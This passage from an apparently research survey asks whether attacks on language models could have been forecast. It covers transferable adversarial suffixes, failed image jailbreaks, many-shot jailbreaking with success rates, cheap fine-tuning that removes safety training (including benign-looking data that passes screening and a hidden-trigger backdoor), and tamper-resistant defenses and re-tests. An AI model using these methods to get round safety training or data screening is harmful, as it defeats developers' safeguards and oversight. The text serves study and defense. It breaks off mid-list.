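Researchers had some reason to think the suffixes would probably transfer. They had known for a decade that adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. Zou and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Jones and colleagues in which about half of a set of short prompts, built on GPT-2 to produce toxic text, also worked on OpenAI's davinci-002. Getting a safety-trained chatbot to answer a forbidden request is harder, so half would have been too high a forecast to apply to every model. That forecast would still have been much closer than zero to the results for four of the five.

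Outside experts treated the result as important, but it is hard to tell from their comments what they had expected. In the *New York Times*, Metz (2023) quoted Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, calling the paper "a game changer". Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test the technology behind ChatGPT, said it showed the "brittleness" of the defenses, which sounds more like he had suspected the weakness than been shocked by it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said they were working on better protection. The programmer Simon Willison tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT the same day and reported in his link blog for *27th July 2023* that it worked as described.

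### When suffixes transfer

In later tests, suffixes transferred less reliably than the July results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tried suffixes on 13 open models and found poor, inconsistent transfer. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes built directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good answers were easy to jailbreak, although they refused harmful requests that had no suffix. The difference between the two groups may be less sharp than these results suggest, since Zou and colleagues had succeeded on 84% of requests to Llama 2, which Meta also trained on human preferences.

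Kolter said in his talk that nobody knew why the suffixes transferred. He thought the most likely cause was that companies train their models on largely the same text, so the models learn to respond to the same meaningless patterns.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the related explanation that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many kinds on 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness and helpfulness of those answers.

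To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. This gives each model a set of links between prompts, G for one and G′ for the other. Their similarity is the number of links that both sets contain, divided by the number that appear in either:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on a very similar model, but only sometimes a good guide when the models were dissimilar. High similarity is therefore a reason to expect a jailbreak to transfer, though low similarity is only weak evidence that it won't.

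To test whether similarity causes transfer rather than just correlating with it, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models more similar by training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Jailbreaks built on the imitating model then transferred better in all three pairs. This supports the suspicion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped the 2023 suffixes work on OpenAI's models. It also means that an attacker might improve transfer to a closed model by training another model on its harmless answers, although the experiment used only open models.

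For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and measured how each suffix changed the model's internal signals. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in those signals that is stronger for harmful requests and makes the model refuse. Suffixes transferred better when they pushed the signals strongly away from this direction, and when the request alone activated it only weakly.

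Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered far less, explaining at most about 5% of the variation in success. A forecaster who expected a suffix built for one request to work mainly on similar requests would therefore have predicted poorly. The refusal direction is a better predictor, but measuring it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

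### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Researchers also had reason to expect image jailbreaks to transfer. Adversarial images had transferred between classifiers, text suffixes had transferred between language models, and image attacks reliably broke vision-language models (models that read both pictures and text) when the attacker had the weights. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) cited these three findings as their reason for testing transfer on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

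The images always jailbroke the models they were built on and almost never any others. An image built on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none outside the group. Sharing a language model or an image-processing component made no difference.

Image jailbreaks transferred only between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues started several models from identical weights and gave some of them extra training data. An image built on one model raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for. Images built on eight near-copies of a target usually jailbroke the target too, but few attackers have that many near-copies of a closed model. The researchers reported that they had failed to find transferable image jailbreaks but did not claim that none exist.

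The most dangerous kind of attack therefore depended on whether the attacker had access to the model's weights. In the June 2023 tests, attackers had that access, and image attacks broke every model tested while text attacks mostly failed. Text was the better choice against a model whose weights the attacker lacked.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network can compute the same output from a rotated version of those numbers if its weights are rotated to match. Any change to x then affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

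An attack on the internal numbers does not transfer. Adding a change δ to them moves the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random and the attacker picks the best δ of a given size for the first network, the effect on the second is typically about 1/√H as large. That is about 1.6% for H = 4,096, a common size in language models, and half the time the output moves in the wrong direction.

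Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers, because many vision-language models attach a separate image component to an existing language model. Text is the input the language models share. To test this, they built text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Some suffixes transferred, with success rates up to 100%, but a single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. The theory explains why text can transfer when images do not, but it does not predict which models a particular suffix will work on.

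### Suffixes and current models

Companies could easily block the published strings, and Kolter thought they had at first done little more than that. In December 2023, a suffix still worked about half the time on GPT-3.5. Blocking a known string doesn't protect against new ones, and the search can produce as many new strings as an attacker wants.

Recent work on suffixes has mostly used small open models, and even among these, results vary widely. Ball and colleagues tested four and found that suffixes transferred readily between requests on Qwen 2.5 but much less on Llama 3.2. Neither these results nor the 2023 rates for GPT-4 and Claude are a sound basis for forecasting attacks on the leading closed models of 2026, which have had years more safety training and often run behind separate classifiers. FAR.AI did not test suffixes optimised on an open model against the two leading models that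 resisted its jailbreaks in July 2026.

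## Many-shot jailbreaking (2024)

Anthropic published the many-shot jailbreaking attack in April 2024. It uses ordinary language instead of meaningless suffixes and relies on an ability that researchers had known about since 2020, so it is a good test of whether they could have predicted an attack from known facts.

### In-context learning and longer prompts

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists English sentences with their French translations and ends with a new English sentence, the model will usually translate it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as the researchers allowed, usually 10 to 100.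 Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

The number of examples depended on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens. According to Anthropic's post announcing the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows were about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023. When the post was published, some models could take in a million tokens or more.

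### The attack

Anil, Durmus and colleagues describe the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and then adds the question they want answered. Each invented exchange is a "shot". The basic attack needed developer access, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

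The paper reports these success rates for four kinds of harmful request to Claude 2.0, then one of Anthropic's leading models:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

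A tester who stopped at eight examples would have seen the attack fail almost every time and could easily have concluded that safety training had solved the problem.

Examples from several topics other than deception worked about as well on deceptive requests as examples of deception did, but examples from a single unrelated topic failed. Part of the team also repeated the test on Claude 2.0 with separate code and a public benchmark of 200 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 31% of the time with 128 examples, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack on that benchmark.

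The evidence for other companies' models is weaker because it comes from a much easier task than getting a model to write harmful instructions. Anil and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about psychopathic traits, and about 128 examples were enough to make the models give the undesirable answer nearly every time.

### The power law

The researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which they could do even when the model never actually gave that answer. They found that it followed a power law:

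−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and E is the average over questions. The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how quickly it falls as n grows, and K sets its lower limit.

If C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, the right side is 8 with one example, which corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. With 64 examples, the right side is 8/√64 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the right side.

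These percentages are success rates only if the harmful answer is a single fixed word and its probability is the same for every question. For a long answer, the formula gives the probability of one exact wording, which stays tiny even when the model is almost certain to comply in other words. A forecaster would need another step to convert the curve into a success rate.

The curve is still useful for forecasting because it can show a trend while the success rate is near zero. Anil and colleagues say that developers can use it to forecast how long a prompt an attack will need. However, they fitted their curves to results they already had, and did not report testing a forecast from short prompts on longer ones. They also found that a modified formula fit better for small numbers of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small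 open model. This law concerns examples within one prompt and is separate from the power laws for repeated attempts.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six sets of harmless questions, which suggests that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging that useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper curves, so they needed fewer examples.

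### Why safety training only delayed the attack

Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. To show why that matters, the invented figures below give the probability of the harmful answer before training, after training that doubles C, and after a hypothetical fix that raises K to 3.

| Examples | C = 8, K = 0 | C = 16, K = 0 | C = 8, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.002% |
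| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 3.9% |

In a test with one example, doubling C makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely, but the attacker can undo the improvement by using four times as many examples. Raising K has a much smaller effect in the one-example test but keeps the probability below 5% however long the prompt gets. Reducing α to zero would also work, since extra examples would then make no difference.

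The delay can be long if the curve is shallow. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 but about 1,000 when α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that this delay might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. However, they found that adding another jailbreak to the prompt can lower C again, so the attacker needs fewer examples.

The researchers saw the same pattern in ordinary safety training and in training aimed at this attack. In the targeted training, they taught models to answer harmlessly after up to 10 harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. C rose, but α barely changed. The conclusion that hundreds of examples would still succeed therefore depends on extending the curve well beyond 30. It also applies only to the training methods they tried on Anthropic's models of the time, and they left open the possibility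 that a different kind of training would work.

### Defenses that change the prompt

Shortening the context window would stop the attack, but customers wanted a long one. The team instead tried adding text to each prompt before the model read it.

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) proposed one such defense, which puts examples of refusals before the user's prompt. When Wei and colleagues tested it, one or two refusals reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 91% to 6%. Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. The earlier result was a poor guide to how the defense would perform against a different attack on a different model.

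A written warning placed before and after the prompt did much better, reducing the success rate from 61% to 2%. But the attack was not adapted to the warning, so 2% is not a safe forecast for an attacker who knows about it. Anil and colleagues also left for later work how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness.

### Who could have predicted it

By the end of 2020, readers of the GPT-3 paper knew that a model usually follows a pattern better when given more examples. They had little reason to think about using hundreds of harmful examples, because that many would not have fitted in the model's context window. In December 2022, *Structured Prompting* extended in-context learning to 1,000 examples, when a prompt typically held between 5 and 100.

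The theoretical argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, April 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, and safety training as a way of making the second very unlikely. Each badly behaved sentence in the prompt is evidence that the second writer is at work. If that writer starts with odds of one in a million and each sentence doubles them, the odds are about even after 20 sentences, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

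Wolf and colleagues proved that if the two writers remain distinguishable at any prompt length, every behaviour that training has left even slightly possible has some prompt that can bring it out. Safety training that makes the bad writer rarer only lengthens the prompt required. They thus anticipated the later finding that training delays the attack, although the odds in this simple version grow much faster than a power law implies.

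Short versions of the attack had been published by then or appeared soon after. In May 2023, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* listed "few-shot hacking" among its types of jailbreak. In October, Wei and colleagues reported that the attack's success rate on Vicuna rose from 0% with no examples to 10% with one and 44% with five. They also tried shortening the examples to fit more in, but the model copied the short answers and gave nothing harmful.

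The closest thing to a published prediction appeared in November 2023, when the philosopher Millière (2023) argued in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that in-context learning resembles temporary fine-tuning, so harmful examples in a prompt should undo safety training much as harmful training data does. By then GPT-4 could take 32,000 tokens and Claude 2 100,000, and he warned that longer context windows gave attackers more room to do this. Citing Wolf and colleagues, he wrote, "Better initial alignment simply means that longer prompts are needed for misalignment." He gave no probability or number of examples, but he was right about both the method and the limits of safety training five months before Anthropic published. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their view of long-context risks overlaps heavily with his.

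By November 2023, a well-informed forecaster could reasonably have thought it more likely than not that hundreds of harmful examples would jailbreak at least one leading model. This inference was less certain than it looks now. Vicuna was a weakly defended open model, and eight examples had barely affected Claude 2.0. It was also unclear how far in-context learning would keep improving with more examples. Two weeks after Anthropic's post, Google DeepMind's *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) still presented large gains from hundreds or thousands of harmless examples as a new finding. Nothing published by November 2023 showed whether jailbreaking Claude 2.0 would take 50 examples or 5,000.

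Developers were better placed to find out, since they had the long context windows and could measure small changes in their models' probabilities. Anil and colleagues call the case a "cautionary tale" about how longer windows can create weaknesses "unanticipated/unexplored by developers prior to deployment". That wording covers both failing to predict the attack and suspecting it but making the bad decision not to test it.

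Anthropic wrote in its post that the attack "scales surprisingly well" and that harmless-looking improvements can have "unforeseen consequences". This is some evidence that the results surprised the company, but it wrote the post after seeing them. It also wrote that others would probably discover the attack soon, because it was simple and its short versions were already public. Anthropic evidently thought that by April 2024 outsiders could infer the full attack from the short versions.

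Neither the paper nor the post reports a probability estimate recorded before the experiments. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing, but neither document reports what those developers had expected or how they reacted. The developers' decisions to release long-context models are weak evidence of what they expected, because a company may release a product despite expecting attacks on it.

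### Longer contexts in 2025 and 2026

Later work casts some doubt on the in-context learning explanation that made the attack look predictable. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than what the examples said. Repeating the same examples, or even using random filler text, could get past a model's safety training, and learning from harmful examples cannot explain why filler works. A forecaster who reasoned from in-context learning would have predicted the success of Anthropic's attack but probably not of this simpler one.

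Some models were still vulnerable in May 2026, when *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reported that adding one example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt substantially reduced attack success, both on open-weight models and on models available only through developer access. The 20 refusals that did little for Claude 2.0 came at the beginning of the prompt, so the position of the examples may matter more than their number, though the two studies used different models.

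These results are a limited guide to the leading models of late 2026, because the 2025 tests stopped at 128,000 tokens, far short of a million-token window, and the 2026 study predates the newest models. Hundreds of harmful exchanges in one prompt should also be easier for separate classifiers to detect than a single disguised request, though prompts that use random filler instead would give them less to detect.

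## Removing safety training by fine-tuning on little data

Shortly before Millière compared harmful prompts to harmful training data in November 2023, several teams showed that a small amount of harmful data can undo a model's safety training. Their attacks worked on open-weight models and on closed models whose developers sold fine-tuning as a service.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training. Someone supplies pairs of requests and answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In symbols, it looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

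−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a request and aᵢ is the answer it should get. Nothing in the formula protects what the model learned earlier. Harmful answers lower the total just as harmless ones do, and since a model uses the same weights for everything, training on harmless tasks can also disturb its refusals.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If part of the model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, LoRA changes the output to

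h = Wx + BAx

and trains only A and B, which are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, A and B together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

### What developers and researchers expected

Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. To test safety, human raters judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. The paper describes the safety training in detail, but Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) noted in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that it does not discuss attackers who remove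 this training by fine-tuning. Meta may have overlooked the threat, or may have expected it but judged the models too weak to do much harm.

OpenAI was more explicit when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers the following month. It said it would screen their training data for unsafe material to "preserve the default model's safety features". This policy makes sense only if the data that damages safety training usually looks unsafe and the screening usually catches it.

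Earlier research gave reasons for doubt. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (August 2023) found that this was common in fine-tuned language models and worse in larger ones, but its conclusions were about knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, not refusals. In 2022, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had warned in *Self-Destructing Models* that a malicious actor could adapt an openly available model to "nearly any harmful use-case".

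By August 2023, a careful reader could therefore have predicted that fine-tuning would weaken refusals. Predicting how many examples an attacker would need was much harder, because readers could not tell from these works whether it would be ten or a hundred thousand.

### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that ten examples were enough to undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 other requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, it rose from 0.3% to 50% after only five weight updates on ten examples, and to 80% with fifty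 examples.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 examples and an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) to attack eight open-weight models from five organisations. They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm absent from the training data. The models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the attack and to at least 98% after it. Meta had used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of one of these models, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but 50 harmful examples raised its rate from 0% to 93%.

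Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, with LoRA and spent less than $200. They did not publish their training data. The model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the attack and five afterward.

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI gave the researchers access as part of a red-teaming project. They wrote that one might expect the most powerful models to be less susceptible to such attacks. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, using answers from a weaker model without safeguards. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test prompts, up from 6.8% before. The researchers estimated that repeating the attack would cost less than $245, mostly for writing the requests in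 the training examples.

| Study | Model | Harmful training examples | Cost | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | 0% | 99.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | not published | under $200 | 5.0% | 99.4% |

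The percentages are not strictly comparable. For example, Qi and colleagues counted only the worst answers, while Lermen and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. But the increases are too large for such differences to explain. The costs aren't strictly comparable either, because Qi and colleagues reported only the training fee.

The attacks also left the models' general abilities nearly intact. GPT-4's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and the largest Llama 2 model's score rose slightly. Fine-tuning therefore avoided the loss of quality that some jailbreaks cause.

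Qi and colleagues used the word "surprisingly" when they reported how few examples they needed. Yang and colleagues also called it surprising that training only in English removed refusals in Chinese and French. Both teams wrote this after seeing their results. A later survey on emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, recorded researchers' predictions before they saw the results.

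The cost of removing safety training kept falling after 2023, so a prediction based on that year's costs would soon have been wrong too. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The paper reports using standard methods to remove the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An attacker who uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, can also share those weights so that others don't have to repeat the work.

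Intuitions about LoRA were also unreliable. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) tested models that read both images and text, and found that LoRA left them less safe than full fine-tuning on the same data, which included some harmful examples. One might expect LoRA to disturb safety training less, because it trains far fewer parameters. With the harmful examples removed, the two methods gave similar results.

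### Harmless data and the limits of screening

OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in Qi and colleagues' largest attack. A stricter filter could have stopped this attack, because GPT-4 rated all 100 examples as harmful when the researchers asked it to grade them.

Their other experiments were a bigger problem for the policy. In one, they wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to be obedient. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged the examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised the share of its answers that got the worst grade from 0% to 87.3%.

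Qi and colleagues also trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers that customers might use innocently. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

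*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple weighted sum of a model's internal signals can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. The model seems to keep the distinction but stop acting on it, which might help explain why so little training is enough to weaken refusals.

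OpenAI improved its filter after Zhan and colleagues reported their attack, but their training examples still passed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) reported that the filter blocked its harmful datasets for GPT-4. Harmless datasets passed, and fine-tuning on them raised the average harmfulness of GPT-4's answers from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5, so the model lost its safety features even though the filter by then worked as OpenAI had said it would.

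Developers can instead mix examples of refusals into a customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The team trained one model to misbehave only when a request contained a hidden trigger. It gave the worst answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of those with the trigger, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have badly underestimated the risk.

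Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI, 2024) concluded in a policy brief that closed models that customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open models than policy debates had assumed. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened customers' training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not.

### Defenses meant to survive fine-tuning

The developer of an open-weight model can't screen the data others use to fine-tune it, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. In 2022, Henderson and colleagues proposed training a model so that it is harder to adapt to harmful tasks, and called the result a self-destructing model. In 2024, two teams made stronger claims for such defenses in language models.

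Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's internal signals for harmful material toward random noise, which is meant to remove the information instead of only teaching the model to refuse. Its developers, Rosati and colleagues, reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start in a similar way and then train the model against simulated attackers. Their method, TAR, repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous material for 64 steps (a step is one update of the weights), and measures how well the safeguard survived. It then adjusts the original model so that the next copy will resist better. The method minimises

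λ₁ · E[ L₁(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L₁ is low if the safeguard survived, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L₂ is low if the original model is still good at harmless tasks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

This is similar to adversarial training for image classifiers, except that the attacker changes weights instead of pixels. Both methods are limited because the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate. The choice of L₁ also mattered. With one version, the model learned to hinder the simulated attacker for only the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered.

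Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and they tested it against 28 attacks, much more testing than most developers of image defenses had done. Both teams also stated which attacks they meant to resist. Their claims still did not hold up, which suggests that careful testing by a defense's own developers is not enough to make a robustness claim reliable.

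### The re-test

Xiangyu Qi, who had co-led the ten-example study, then examined both defenses with a group that included Henderson and Carlini. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used only fine-tuning attacks, as the developers had, and mostly tested cases that the developers claimed their defenses covered.

For RepNoise, they used the developers' own model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code presented the examples in the same order every time, so they turned on random shuffling and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffle. They reproduced the published results with shuffling off, but with it on, two of the three main settings had at least one run in which the protected model became almost as harmful as an unprotected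 one after the same attack.

Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, also with five seeds each, and found that changing only the seed could defeat that defense too. If one run in five succeeds, a developer who runs the attack once will probably see it fail, while an attacker can keep trying until it works.

Other small changes also made a large difference to the measured robustness:

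- using a different implementation of the same training procedure
- slightly changing the training settings, such as how the size of the updates varies over time
- changing the format of the test questions.

None of these required a new idea. The same was true when image defenses failed against attacks simpler than the ones their developers had tried. A forecaster who knew that history would have had good reason to doubt the 5,000-step claim, even without knowing what would break it.

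Qi and colleagues also questioned a common test of these defenses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which is meant to measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing. But supposedly deleted information was often easy to recover, and they warned in the first version of their paper that the score was sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost the knowledge.

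The re-test showed that the defenses could fail, but Qi and colleagues accepted that they might still make attacks harder. They recommended making limited claims about such defenses, like the ratings for household safes. One of those ratings certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

In their current paper, Tamirisa and colleagues cite the re-test and thank five of its authors. They make a narrower claim, that TAR resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and they tested it against 26 attacks. They report that the model scored an average of 35.2% on the biology questions after attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61.3% for the best competing defense. On chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR kept the average below 29%. An attacker who chose the most effective attack would do better than these averages.

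TAR also reduced accuracy on harmless subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. A version designed to protect refusals worked much less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary safety training. The developers acknowledged that the defense was less reliable against some attacks, including those that, like LoRA, train only a small part of the model. They predicted that future work could "easily" fix these weaknesses. A year later, *Jailbreak-Tuning* still called resistance to tampering an unsolved problem.

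### Leaving dangerous material out of the original training

Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model still has in some form. If the model never learned it, the attacker has to find suitable material and teach it, which should take far more than ten examples. In 2023, Yang and colleagues recommended filtering the training data for this reason. Lermen and colleagues thought filtering might help somewhat, but not with knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses.

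O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's original training data. They reported that their models appeared to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier study had used to try to get dangerous biological information from a language model of at least a billion parameters. They compared the studies mainly by number of training steps, which they called a rough measure because the models, data and amount of text per step also differed. The figures from earlier studies measure how long each team ran its attack rather than how much training the attack needed to succeed.

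Filtering training data has so far held up better than RepNoise or TAR, but it solves a narrower problem. It can keep a model from learning a specialised subject, but not from writing threats or scams, which require only ordinary language skills. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a document that a user gives it. Since developers have to filter the data before the original training, they can't use this method to protect a model they have already released.

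Adding training data may also make good behaviour more durable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action, such as deceiving their developers. A model whose original training included many invented stories of well-behaved AI systems chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed and 45% for one trained on unfiltered text. Some of the benefit survived ordinary safety training, but this is only weak evidence that it would survive an attack, because ordinary safety training isn't designed to undo good behaviour.

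### Open-weight defenses in 2026

Researchers still lack an agreed way to check claims about resistance to fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in the field, in which studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a shared set of tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Shared tests make results comparable, but as with AutoAttack for image classifiers, passing them would not show that a defense can resist an attack designed to break that defense.

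In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that simple attacks can defeat defenses against fine-tuning in open-weight models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a test, because people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal signals, which takes far fewer resources than training. So even if a developer correctly predicts that a safeguard will survive 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, the safeguard may not prevent misuse.

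Developers could learn more by removing a model's safeguards before release and measuring what it can then do, as Lermen and colleagues urged in 2023. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were doing this thoroughly.

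## Language-model defenses and attacks that were re-tested

Later tests found that many language-model defenses were weaker than their developers had reported, and so were many attacks. Someone who accepts the published results will therefore expect too few attacks to succeed when relying on defense papers and too many when relying on attack papers.

### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-tested twelve defenses for language models. Some of them had earlier done the same for image classifiers. Some of the twelve defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending messages or editing files.

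The defenses work in four ways:

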